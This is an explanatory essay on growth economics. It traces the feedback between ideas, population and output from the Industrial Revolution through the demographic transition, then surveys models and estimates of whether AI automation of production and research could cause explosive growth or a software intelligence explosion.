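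English productivity grew 2% a decade after 1600, no faster than it would in a golden age. In 1700 England was still poorer than the Dutch Republic, whose best century was already over, so a well-informed observer could reasonably have expected England's growth to fade too. Instead, it continued and then sped up.

Broadberry and Fukao find a similar pattern in yearly income figures. Britain and the Netherlands overtook Italy and Spain mainly because their economies shrank less often and less severely, rather than because they grew faster in good years. So researchers who look for the one invention that made England grow may miss much of what made it different.

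### Why growth took off, and whether it could happen again

Several economists attribute the take-off to pressures that had been building for millennia. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, uses the same feedback between population and ideas as Kremer and adds institutions that reward inventors, such as property rights. In the simulation, this feedback makes a take-off likely sooner or later, but the date depends heavily on the share of output that goes to inventors. If that share doesn't rise, the Industrial Revolution comes more than 300 years later. On Jones's account, growth could accelerate again if higher output once more led to more research, or if societies devoted a much larger share of their resources to research.

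Scale is less helpful for explaining where the take-off happened. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel points out that China had about thirty times as many people as Britain and comparable technology, yet Britain produced most of the key inventions. Kremer's point about shared ideas is a reasonable reply, since Europe had borrowed heavily from Asia and the Arab world until the fifteenth century. But if ideas were shared that widely, the theory can only be used to predict roughly when growth should accelerate, not where.

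Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott (2002) propose a different mechanism. In their model, people can produce goods with a method that needs land or with one that needs only labour and capital. At first the second method is too inefficient to be profitable. Both methods improve while Malthusian conditions keep wages roughly constant, so the second eventually becomes profitable. Production then moves away from land, and population growth no longer holds incomes down.

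The fall in land's importance in England fits this model well. It also strengthens idea feedback. Under Malthusian conditions, B equals λ minus β times land's share. With λ = 1 and the modern estimate of 3.1 for β, the English figure of 0.54 for land's share gives a B of −0.67, so growth slows as population rises. When land's share falls to 0.29, B is 0.1, and growth accelerates. The formula only roughly describes England in 1860, when Malthusian conditions were already weakening, but it shows how feedback that was too weak to accelerate growth could become strong enough when a scarce input matters less. A similar change could happen again with another scarce input. But Hansen and Prescott assume that the land-free method keeps improving, so their model doesn't explain what drove the improvement or why the method became profitable first in Britain.

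Oded Galor and David Weil (2000) focus on families. As population grows, technology improves faster and education becomes more valuable. Parents eventually have fewer children and spend more on each child's schooling. Better-educated people then improve technology faster still, and smaller families let income per person rise.

In England, the move to smaller families came too late to have started growth. Richer people still tended to have more children until the late nineteenth century, more than 250 years after productivity began to rise. Smaller families may not have been necessary for large gains in income. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that, with land less important and productivity growing 6% a decade, real wages could eventually have risen 19-fold without any fall in birth rates. Galor and Weil's theory is more convincing about what happened after the take-off than about what started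 it. It also gives little reason to expect another take-off, because the move to smaller families breaks the link from higher output to more people.

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, gives most weight to knowledge and the institutions that spread it. Earlier societies produced important inventions, including the water mill and the printing press, but progress slowed once people adopted them. He argues that later growth continued because science and practical skill began to support each other. Scientists explained why a technique worked, craftspeople used the explanation to improve it, and their results gave scientists new problems to study.

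Mokyr's account fits the evidence that technology mattered less to growth before industry. Garfinkel notes that China's earlier growth came largely from new crops, reclaimed land and better markets. The account also helps explain why population alone was a poor predictor of invention. Maddison counts nine universities in the British colonies of North America in 1776, for 2.5 million people. Brazil, the Caribbean and the Spanish colonies had more than 17 million people but only two universities, which concentrated on theology and law. Mokyr's account doesn't imply when a second acceleration would happen. A second acceleration would require another lasting change in how people produce and share knowledge, and bad institutions could prevent it.

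Allen emphasises prices instead. British workers were expensive and British coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour by burning coal were profitable in Britain but would have lost money elsewhere. Higher productivity then raised wages and made the next machine worth inventing. This explains why industrialisation started in Britain better than any theory based on world population. But English productivity growth began around 1600, long before steam power was important, so prices may explain why growth took an industrial form but not how it began. If Allen is right, another acceleration could start wherever people find a cheap substitute for an expensive input, and its timing would depend a good deal on luck.

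These explanations are partly compatible. A large stock of ideas, a scientific culture and cheap coal could all have been necessary, and the English figures don't distinguish between them. Bouscasse and colleagues add other possible causes from around 1600, including the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, printing, rising literacy and foreign trade.

### How much two cases can show

Farming and industry both loosened a limit set by land. Farmers got more food from each hectare, and coal supplied energy that would otherwise have required huge areas of forest and pasture. In both cases, the new way of producing things existed long before it had much effect on world growth. Cereals were first domesticated 4,000 to 5,000 years before Hanson's date for when farming became dominant. Sustained productivity growth began in England about three centuries before world growth reached 3% a year.

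The differences are at least as important. Farming mainly increased the number of people, while industry eventually made them much richer. Farming also arose separately in many regions, but industrial methods spread from Britain so quickly that no other region had time to develop them independently. According to Broadberry and Fukao, modern economic growth had been under way in the United States for decades by 1870 and was about to start in Japan. So we cannot know whether a world without Britain would have industrialised a century later, a thousand years later or not at all.

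Historians picked out these two events because growth rose afterwards, and any two large events have something in common, so the comparison should also include the spells of growth that ended. If we add England to the five golden ages above, only one of six led to lasting growth. The list is too short to give a usable probability, and it leaves out spells that historians never noticed, but it is a reason to be careful about reading a promising century as the start of a new regime. In *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?* (1997), Mokyr warned more generally against drawing "inappropriate mechanical inferences" about the present from the past. The two accelerations show that a very long period of slow growth can end, but not how often that happens or whether a third would have the same kind of cause.

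## Why growth stopped accelerating

Growth at the technological frontier has gone from accelerating to steady only once, in the late nineteenth century. The usual explanation is the demographic transition, after which higher output no longer led to larger families. This explanation has to account for why growth stopped accelerating and why it then held at about 2% a year instead of fading.

### Population growth rose, peaked and fell

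Birth rates often fell decades after death rates, and population grew unusually fast in between. Births per woman began to fall in the leading industrial countries in about 1880. Poorer countries went through the same change later, so world population growth kept rising. It peaked at 2.1% in 1968 by Roodman's figures, or in 1962 according to Golosovsky's *Models of the World human population growth* (2018).

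A population needs slightly more than two births per woman to stay constant. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) cites United Nations figures of 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China, 1.4 for Japan and 1.3 for Italy and Spain.

Kremer's full model reproduces this rise and fall by assuming that population growth increases with income while people are poor, reaches a maximum, and then falls as incomes rise further.

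With α = 2/3, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income constant. This is easy when technology improves by 0.1% a year, because population only has to grow by 0.3%. But a larger population improves technology faster, so population then has to grow faster too. It will do so only if people are a little richer, so income rises slowly.

If population can never grow by more than 2% a year, then once technology improves by more than 0.67% a year, people can't multiply fast enough to use up the gains, and income per person rises. Once income passes the level at which population growth peaks, population growth falls and more of each improvement goes into higher incomes. If technology improves by 2% a year and population grows by 1%, income per person grows by 1.67%.

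Kremer assumes, rather than derives, that population growth falls at high incomes. He lists several possible reasons, including that parents with higher wages give up more income for the time they spend on children, and that women's pay rises relative to men's. His model therefore explains how accelerating technology eventually makes people rich enough for these reasons to matter, but not why they then have fewer children.

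### Why growth became steady instead of stopping

The research equation shows what happens next. Dividing it by A gives the growth rate of technology, g:

g = δ·L^λ / A^β

More researchers raise the top of the fraction, and better technology raises the bottom, because ideas get harder to find. The growth rate stays constant only if top and bottom grow equally fast. If the research workforce grows at rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at βg. Setting these equal gives

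g = λn/β

With λ = 1 and β = 3, a research workforce that grows 3% a year produces 1% annual growth in technology, so technology doubles in 70 years. By then, each 1% improvement takes eight times as much research (2³), and there are about eight times as many researchers.

Growth returns to this rate after a disturbance. If technology is improving by 2% a year with the same 3% growth in researchers, the denominator grows by 6% and the numerator by only 3%, so progress slows. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, calculates that getting halfway from 2% back to 1% takes 14 years if β is 3, 41 years if it is 1, and 203 years if it is 0.2.

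In semi-endogenous growth models, technology comes from research inside the economy, but how fast it improves in the long run depends on population growth, because the share of people doing research can't rise forever. A permanent research subsidy would speed up growth for a while and leave the country richer, but growth would eventually return to its old rate.

Under Malthusian conditions, the same equation gave accelerating growth because better technology raised L. Once better technology stopped raising L, B could fall from a positive value to zero without any change in how people find ideas.

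If β is above zero, growth would have stopped accelerating even if birth rates hadn't fallen. A population that grew at a constant 3% a year, because people couldn't have children any faster, would also have led to steady economic growth. The fall in births lowered that steady rate.

Values of λ and β that fit both periods are harder to find. If λ = 1 and β = 3, growth could have accelerated in the earlier period only if land's share was below a third. Kremer's values (λ = 1.2, β = 0.6) avoid this problem, but they depend on the assumption that the number of researchers grew only as fast as the population, at 1% a year. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) puts the growth of research effort at 4.2% a year. Using that figure with the rest of Kremer's numbers raises β to about 2.5 and lowers the historical B from 1 to about 0.4. Growth still accelerates before the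 transition, but much less sharply than Kremer's population regressions suggest.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). They compared productivity growth with the number of researchers in the whole US economy and in particular industries, products and firms. Research effort rose substantially almost everywhere they looked, while growth stayed level or fell. If β were zero, a constant number of researchers would produce constant percentage growth.

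Their most famous example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, or 35% growth a year. By the end, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort had grown by about 7% a year, and 7 divided by 35 gives a β of 0.2.

The β for chip density is one of the lowest that Bloom and colleagues found. Each doubling of density raised the effort needed for further progress by only about 15%, but there were nearly twenty doublings, so the total increase was large. For corn and soybeans, β is around 6 or 7, so after productivity doubles, the next 1% gain takes at least 64 times as much effort. For the US economy as a whole, β is about 3 if λ is 1.

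*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a later article in Asterisk, disputes this interpretation of the numbers because Bloom and colleagues infer research productivity from growth and the number of researchers. Anything else that slows growth will therefore make ideas look harder to find.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses 45 years of data on patenting by US firms to split the path from research to growth into two steps. In the first, from research to ideas, firms now get more patents for a given research input than they used to. In the second, from ideas to growth, firms whose patenting grows faster still raise their productivity faster, and this relation has been fairly steady. However, the growth that remains after allowing for patents has declined.

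*The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 working paper, offers one reason successful research might not raise overall growth. Using US Census Bureau data on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, it finds that the returns to research have risen sharply. It also finds signs that innovations become obsolete sooner, because they increasingly displace rivals' technology. A company can profit from such an innovation even if the economy gains little.

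Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since a company can split one invention across several patents. But if patents had simply become more trivial, their relation to firms' growth should have weakened, and Fort and colleagues don't find that. Their results are a good reason to doubt that scientists are running out of discoveries. They are much weaker evidence against the formula λn/β, because β measures how much extra research the economy needs to keep growing, whatever the reason. Faster obsolescence would also raise β, although governments might find it easier to address rivalry between companies than a shortage of discoveries.

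### Where 2% growth came from

In semi-endogenous theory, all long-run growth in income per person comes from population growth, but in Jones's accounting of US growth since the 1950s, population growth explains a much smaller share.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Why it can't rise for ever |
|---|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 | People can spend only part of their lives studying |
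| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share can't exceed 100% |
| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 | The gains end when nothing is in the wrong place |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | The share can't exceed 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Lasts as long as the population grows |
| Total | 2.0 | |

Average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, or slightly under a year per decade. Each extra year typically raises a worker's productivity by 5% to 7%. This source of growth has already weakened, because the share of young people finishing high school and college began to level off in the 1990s. The figure for talent reflects changes such as the opening of the professions to more than white men, who made up 94% of US doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60% in 2010 (Jones 2023, *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*).

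After subtracting these gains, Jones attributes the remaining percentage point of annual growth to new ideas. He assumes that λ/β is one third, so the research workforce must have grown by 3% a year. One point of that came from population growth and two from the rising share of workers in research. If the share stops rising and population keeps growing by 1% a year, growth from ideas falls to a third of a percent.

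Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The official statistics miss a lot of research, such as the work of starting a new kind of company, and it is unclear how much foreign research to include. The split also depends on the assumed value of λ/β. If it were 1, a workforce growing by 1% a year would account for the whole percentage point. But the United States has clearly put more of its resources into ideas. Investment in research, software and entertainment rose from around 1% of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6%.

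The theory doesn't explain why income per person in the United States followed such a straight line. By these figures, the country has grown about six times as fast as its long-run rate, λn/β, so that rate can't be the reason. Several temporary boosts must have added up to about the same total decade after decade, and nothing in the equation requires this. Jones suggests in the 2023 paper that a major new technology every few decades, such as electricity or the semiconductor, may have kept the trend going.

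The preliminary study *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes a related argument, attributing most US productivity growth to better machines. Machine productivity on a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than human productivity, so automating a task shifts it to the input that improves faster.

### Testing the explanation against its dates

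US income per person has grown at a steady rate since about 1870. Births began to fall across the leading countries about a decade later, and a fall in births in 1880 could hardly have reduced the number of inventors before 1900. World population growth kept rising until the 1960s, so if every person in the world were equally likely to add to technology, growth at the frontier should have accelerated for most of the twentieth century. Kremer expects technology to keep speeding up for some time even after population growth peaks, because past population growth has delayed effects.

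The dates fit better if we count only the countries that produced most of the new technology. US population growth was already falling in the nineteenth century, and much of the later population boom happened in countries where few people could become researchers. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, but Jones thinks both were too poor in 1970 to contribute much to new technology.

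If we count only those countries, however, falling births alone can't explain why growth was steady, because their research workforce grew much faster than their population. A rising share of people in research seems to have made up for slower population growth. The demographic transition is therefore a good explanation of why growth did not keep accelerating through the twentieth century, but a weaker one of why US growth was already steady in 1870.

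More recent figures provide a further test. According to Jones, research employment in the United States grew by 3.2% a year from 1981 to 2002 and by 2.1% from 2002 to 2014. In Japan, growth in research employment fell from 3.3% to 0.5%. US productivity growth slowed at about the same time, from 1.1% a year before 2003 to 0.6% since.

Slower growth in US research employment would reduce productivity growth, but the actual fall was larger and faster than this would imply. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the steady rate of productivity growth would drop from 1.07% to 0.7%. Productivity growth would take about 24 years to get halfway there, but it nearly halved at once. The United States also uses ideas from abroad, so US research employment is only part of the relevant total, but something else probably contributed.

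### Catch-up growth in the world totals

The timing fits better in the world figures, where output sped up and slowed down along with population. Golosovsky finds that growth in the world's surplus product, meaning output per person above subsistence, peaked at about 4% a year in the 1960s, when population growth also peaked. He thinks the two peaks are too sharp and too close together for the usual models to explain, and compares the change to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

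Catch-up growth is a simpler explanation for the peak in output growth, because it can make world growth rise and then fall even when growth at the frontier is steady. Suppose that the frontier countries and the rest of the world each produce half of world output, and the frontier grows by 3% a year. If growth in the rest rises from 1% to 6% as it adopts existing technology, world growth rises from 2% to 4.5%. Once the rest has caught up, it also slows to 3%, and world growth falls to 3%.

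This makes the peak in world output poor evidence that population growth controlled the pace of invention, though it doesn't explain why the frontier itself grew steadily.

### Growth without more researchers

In fully endogenous growth theory, β is zero and a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate forever. Frontier growth would then be steady whatever happens to population, because nothing slows it down.

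The early models of this type, from around 1990, wrongly predict that the huge rise in research effort would make growth accelerate, because more researchers mean faster growth when β is zero. Later versions avoid this by letting the number of products grow too. If there are ten times as many researchers and ten times as many products, each product gets the same amount of research and improves at the same rate as before.

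Bloom and colleagues looked at individual products partly to test this idea. Research on chips and crops rose steeply, but neither improved any faster, which is strong evidence against the idea in those cases. Their examples don't cover the whole economy, but fully endogenous growth needs β to be almost exactly zero, and they found it well above zero in most cases.

### Whether growth was ever exponential

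Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that productivity rises by a constant amount each year rather than by a constant percentage. On a scale where US productivity was 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.0245 a year. That was growth of 2.45% in 1947, but by 2019, when productivity had reached about 2.8, the same increase was less than 0.9%.

Philippon fitted a constant-amount line and an exponential curve to US data from 1947 to 1983 and extended each to 2019. The constant-amount line came much closer to the actual data. He then made ten-year forecasts for 23 countries over 129 years, and the errors were 30% to 60% larger when he assumed exponential growth. In *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), a statistical comparison favours constant amounts even when it starts by assuming they are unlikely.

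The straight line in US income per person is compatible with this. Productivity here means output for given amounts of labour and capital. When it rises, companies also invest in more machines, so output per person rises by larger and larger amounts. Philippon shows that both patterns fit 130 years of US income data almost equally well, and that their forecasts differ clearly only at ten years or more.

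Over longer periods, he finds that the annual increase itself got larger a few times, in Britain between 1650 and 1700 and again around 1830, and in the United States around 1930, after the spread of electricity. On this account, growth accelerated in a few jumps, and it stopped accelerating because no technology since 1930 has produced another jump.

Philippon's pattern seriously challenges the claim that frontier growth is steady, but it is compatible with the research equation. If β is 1, a constant research workforce adds a constant amount to technology each year. Because the workforce has multiplied, constant additions would mean that the same amount of progress takes more and more researchers. That requires a β above 1, and an estimate of 3 would fit. The pattern describes how productivity moves but does not explain the size of the annual increase, so it is more useful for forecasting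 growth than for explaining it.

### Growth when population shrinks

Semi-endogenous theory implies that, without AI, growth will slow. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects that world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then start to fall. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from 30% a decade earlier, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* (2024). A quarter of the world's people already live in countries whose population has peaked (United Nations, 2024).

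A population that grows from 8.2 to 10.3 billion in 60 years grows by an average of just under 0.4% a year. If λ/β is one third and the share of people in research stays constant, technology would improve by about 0.13% a year.

The share of people in research could still rise a good deal. India has only begun to add large numbers of researchers, and women made up just 12% of inventors on patents in 2020, up from 4% in 1976. For the world's research workforce to grow by 2% a year until 2100, the share of people in research would have to become about three and a half times as large. Technology would then improve by about 0.67% a year. Population decline in countries that already do a lot of research would make that growth in the workforce harder to achieve. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024) reports a UN projection that China's population will fall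 from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100.

A constant population would keep producing ideas, but each would improve technology by a smaller percentage than the last. If technology starts out improving by 1% a year and β is 3, the rate falls to 0.25% a year after a century, though income still rises without limit.

If the population shrinks instead, the number of researchers tends towards zero. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones shows that technology then approaches a ceiling, even if β is zero. The table gives the final level of technology if it initially improves by 1% a year.

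| Population decline per year | Final level if β = 0 | Final level if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.4 times today's | 1.9 times today's |
| 1% | 2.7 times today's | 1.6 times today's |

If β is 3 and the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, half of the remaining gain comes in the first 85 years. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, after a book on falling birth rates. A shrinking population would not become much richer just by sharing the existing machines among fewer people, because machines wear out by 3% to 5% or more a year, faster than the population is likely to shrink.

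In another version of the model, parents choose how many children to have. They ignore the ideas their children might contribute to everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A government could correct this by encouraging larger families, but if it waits too long, even the best policy from then on can leave the population shrinking. By then, new ideas are so few compared with the stock of old ones that an extra potential inventor adds almost nothing.

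## How AI could replace population in the feedback

AI could restore the link from output to labour that falling birth rates broke. Davidson illustrates this with an extreme case in which Google announces robots that can do any human job at lower cost. Total labour is then people plus robots, and a society that produces more can build more robots.

Economists who treat AI as a kind of machine reach the same conclusion. At present, machines become less useful as the number per worker grows. If factories kept making laptops and giving them away, people would become more productive for a while, but eventually there would be more laptops than people to use them. AI that can do the laptop user's job removes this limit. The elasticity of substitution between machines and labour then rises above 1, so enough machines can make up for any shortage of workers.

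Davidson mentions other technologies that could have a similar effect, including artificial wombs and software copies of human brains. The argument therefore depends on labour growing with output, whichever technology provides it. AI could do this labour in producing goods, in research, or in both, and each case affects growth differently.

### Machines that do all the work

Suppose machines do everything that workers do now, including building and repairing machines. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines:

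Y = A·K

K is the value of all machines, including the computers that run AI, and A is the output per year from each dollar's worth of them. If people invest a share s of output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate

sA − d

With s = 0.25, A = 1/3 and d = 5%, growth is about 3.3% a year. It continues at that rate without new ideas, because each new machine adds as much output as the last. But 3.3% is close to the world's current growth rate, so full automation doesn't by itself make growth explosive.

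In this model, doubling the level of technology, A, permanently raises growth from 3.3% to about 11.7%, because investment produces twice as much while machines wear out at the same rate. In most growth models, a single improvement in technology makes a country richer but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. Here, steady technical progress makes growth accelerate. Output growth takes about 140 years to reach 30% if A improves by 1% a year, and about 45 years if A improves by 3% a year. Davidson, who draws on a model by the economist William Nordhaus, notes that under steady progress growth rises without limit but output never becomes infinite.

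Growth could start at a much higher rate if AI workers were cheap. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated that hardware able to do one person's work would cost about $15,000, if the software were as efficient as the brain. They based this on the price of computing hardware and a rough figure for the brain's processing speed, 10^15 operations a second. At $15,000 per worker, doubling the US workforce of 165 million would cost about $2.5 trillion, less than 4% of their figure for the country's capital stock.

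Their model has no technical progress, yet the economy grows by 30% a year if people save a fifth of output, which is in line with past saving in Western countries. In terms of the equation above, cheap AI labour raises A from 1/3 to about 1.5. Adding delays of a few years between investing and having the new AI workers reduces growth only slightly.

The result is much more sensitive to cost. If an AI worker costs $150,000 instead, growth in their model falls to about 6%. They also assume that machines wear out at far less than 30% a year, which may be too optimistic for computer chips. If chips lost 20% of their value a year and other machines 5%, growth at the original cost would be about 15%. So the model is a good reason to think growth could be several times as fast as now, but its estimate of 30% growth depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

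### Fixed land and energy

Even an economy without workers needs land, minerals and energy. If these account for a tenth of production and their supply is fixed, the equation becomes

Y = A·K^0.9·W^0.1

where W is the fixed supply. Now each new machine has slightly less land and energy to work with. If technology stops improving, growth fades to zero. If technology improves at a constant rate, growth settles at ten times that rate, so 1% technical progress produces 10% growth a year. In Davidson's version, technology improves only the machines, and the multiple is nine.

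Growth of 9% or 10% would be extraordinary for the whole world, but the rate would be constant. With fixed inputs, the growth rate therefore rises once, rather than endlessly as in the simpler model. The size of the rise depends on the fixed inputs' share of production. If that share is a fifth, 1% technical progress produces only 4% to 5% growth. Technical progress could also be much faster than 1%. In a 2001 model, Hanson assumed that computers would keep doubling in performance every two years, and found that using them to replace all workers would raise growth from 4.3% to 45% a year.

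For growth to keep accelerating despite fixed inputs, technical progress has to accelerate too. This depends on research.

### How much research each improvement has to pay for

In the research equation, after each 1% improvement in technology, research effort must rise by β% to keep progress at the same rate. (With λ = 1, effort is the amount of research labour.) Progress therefore accelerates if each 1% improvement raises effort by more than β%.

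The table applies this test to Malthusian conditions and to machines.

| Who does the work | Extra research effort from 1% better technology | Growth accelerates if β is below |
|---|---|---|
| People under Malthusian conditions, with land's share at a third | 3% | 3 |
| People and machines, with machines' share at 40% | 0.7% | 0.7 |
| Machines do all the research, people make the goods | 1% | 1 |
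| Machines do everything, with fixed inputs' share at 10% | 9% | 9 |

The second row roughly describes the present. Better technology increases output, which pays for more machines, but machines contribute too little to research for the loop to sustain itself. With β at about 3, as in the US economy, Davidson calculates that machines' share would have to rise from 40% to 75% in both production and research before growth accelerated. Full automation easily meets this condition. Erdil and Besiroglu derive a similar one, in which growth accelerates as long as fixed inputs account for less than about a third of production.

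Automating research alone may not be enough to speed up growth. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). If people still have to make the goods, output rises only in proportion to technology, and so does the number of machines the economy can afford. With β at 3, each improvement in technology provides only a third of the extra research needed to keep up the pace, so progress slows even though machines do all of the research. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of economic models of full automation, also conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically on its own, but that automating research might not.

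Davidson has three replies. First, research effort would surge while AI was taking over the work, so growth would at least speed up for a time. Second, automated researchers could work out how to automate production, which he finds the most convincing reply. Third, β may be far below 3 in the fields that matter most for building more AI. The second reply is plausible, but it makes the result depend on robots and factories as well as research. The third has led to a separate literature on AI software.

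Economists who accept these models still disagree about how much to trust them. Davidson thought AI able to replace workers would have a better than one in three chance of leading to explosive growth. He put the overall chance of explosive growth by 2100 above 10%, and at about 30% in an appendix. Erdil and Besiroglu thought widespread automation followed by explosive growth was about as likely as not this century. Both forecasts rely on growth theories that economists have tested only in economies where people did most of the work.

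### Whether better software is enough

AI companies can get more research from the computers they already own by making the software more efficient. Ord shows how this fits into the research equation. Let C be computing power and A the amount of research labour that each unit of it can provide. If AI does all the research on AI, research labour is

L = C·A

Substituting this into the research equation gives

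dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With C constant, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if λ exceeds β. The Malthusian condition, λ above β(1−α), was easier to meet because each gain in technology supported a more than proportional gain in people, whereas doubling software efficiency only allows the same computers to run twice as many AI researchers.

Ord points out that the AI researchers in this model become more numerous but not more intelligent, so it isn't really a model of an intelligence explosion, the runaway improvement in AI's abilities that the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. He thinks the model may be something of a lower bound, because AI could work on improving its abilities as well as its efficiency.

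Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, because progress accelerates when it is above 1. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test every proposed change and record how much stronger the program becomes. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, converts these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and uses the number of tests as the measure of research effort. It estimates λ/β at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is below the threshold, but 1 is well within the margin of error.

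Small differences in the ratio can have very large effects. The next table shows this for four ratios, all within two standard errors of the Stockfish estimate, assuming that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year.

| λ/β | β | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 0.9 | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
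| 0.83 | 1.2 | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 0.56 | 1.8 | 147 years | 340 years |

If the central estimate is right, progress slows, but software still becomes about 1,000 times as efficient in 20 years. If the ratio is two standard errors too high, the same improvement takes centuries. The case in the first row leads to a singularity after about 15 years, provided the generation time (the time for one trip round the loop) can keep shrinking.

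Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. All four median estimates were above 1, but not significantly. Each estimate used a single average rate of progress, with the number of people publishing in the field as the measure of effort. The vision data measure the computing needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs. Neither shows how many AI researchers the same computers could run.

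This problem also affects an earlier estimate that Davidson used, which put β for machine-learning software at only 0.15. If the supply of AI research labour doesn't double when the chosen measure does, comparing that measure's β with λ can't show whether progress would accelerate.

Estimates for language models are no more precise. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models that fall on both sides of 1, with very large uncertainty and poor data on effort and progress. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is more optimistic. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from the available evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Its *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the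 chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%.

If AI labour is the only input research needs, a reasonable reading of this evidence is that sustained acceleration from software alone is about as likely as not. But Epoch AI warns that experiments also use computing power, and that hardware and software have improved together in the past, perhaps because faster chips let researchers try more complicated ideas. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, one common formula for the limit set by computing power implies that even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The need for computing power therefore makes sustained acceleration from software alone less likely than the estimates of λ/β suggest.

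The ratio also doesn't determine the size of the first jump. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats the initial speed-up from AI taking over research, and how far software can improve before reaching its limits, as separate quantities. A company could therefore see several years of very fast progress even if λ/β is below 1.

### Better chips and more of them

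Computing power won't stay constant if AI also helps to design and make chips. The amount of AI research labour depends on the number of chips, their speed and the efficiency of the software. An increase in any of these provides more labour for work on all three.

In the simplest case, where AI does all the research on both software and chip design, progress accelerates if the two fields' values of λ/β sum to more than 1. With software at 0.83, chip design would need a value of just over 0.17. The estimate from Moore's law puts β at 0.2, which gives chip design a ratio of about 5. Acceleration is less certain than this ratio implies, because better chip designs are useful only after factories have produced the new chips, which costs money and takes time.

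Forethought estimates a 65% chance that chip technology alone would sustain acceleration, and about an 80% chance for producing more chips. The higher figure makes sense because adding identical chips doesn't require a new discovery each time. As in the model where machines do all the work, output is reinvested in machines that produce more output.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in a model with two feedback loops, where research in one sector makes research in others more productive. In the technological loop, better software helps researchers improve chips, and better chips help them improve software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes super-exponential if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither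 is strong enough alone.

In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, AI does all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. The important result is that a small amount of automation elsewhere can make up for software returns that are slightly too low. The six-year figure deserves less confidence because the simulation is, by their own account, simple, and it relies on recent trends in AI progress, which may not continue. Davidson also co-wrote some of Forethought's work on software, so the two sets of results are not independent.

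Research could speed up a great deal even if none of these loops is strong enough to sustain acceleration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they argue that it will grow much faster once AI does a large share of research. They estimate that the amount of cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount people can do.

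Suppose technology now improves by 1% a year, and that λ is 1 and β is 3 in the research equation. To fit a century of progress into a decade, research effort would have to jump tenfold at the start and reach about 200 times its present level by the end. If AI research labour began at the human level and then grew tenfold every year, it would pass 200 times that level within two and a half years.

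The claim is therefore plausible even if ideas get much harder to find. But part of the recent growth in AI comes from companies increasing the computing power they use for training by about 4.5 times a year, and spending on it can't outgrow the economy for long. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect less acceleration where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and particle physics. The equation is the same for every field, so it applies best to research that can be done mostly by thinking or simulation.

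### Whether an AI system is like an extra researcher

All these models count AI systems as if they were people. If one system does the work of one researcher, a thousand copies do the work of a thousand, apart from the duplication that λ allows for. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) disputes this. It compares a person and a robot picking apples from similar trees, where the robot can reach only the low branches. Both may pick four apples, but the robot has then used up most of what it can reach. According to the paper, AI agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of skilled human work, but running an agent twice didn't produce two weeks' worth.

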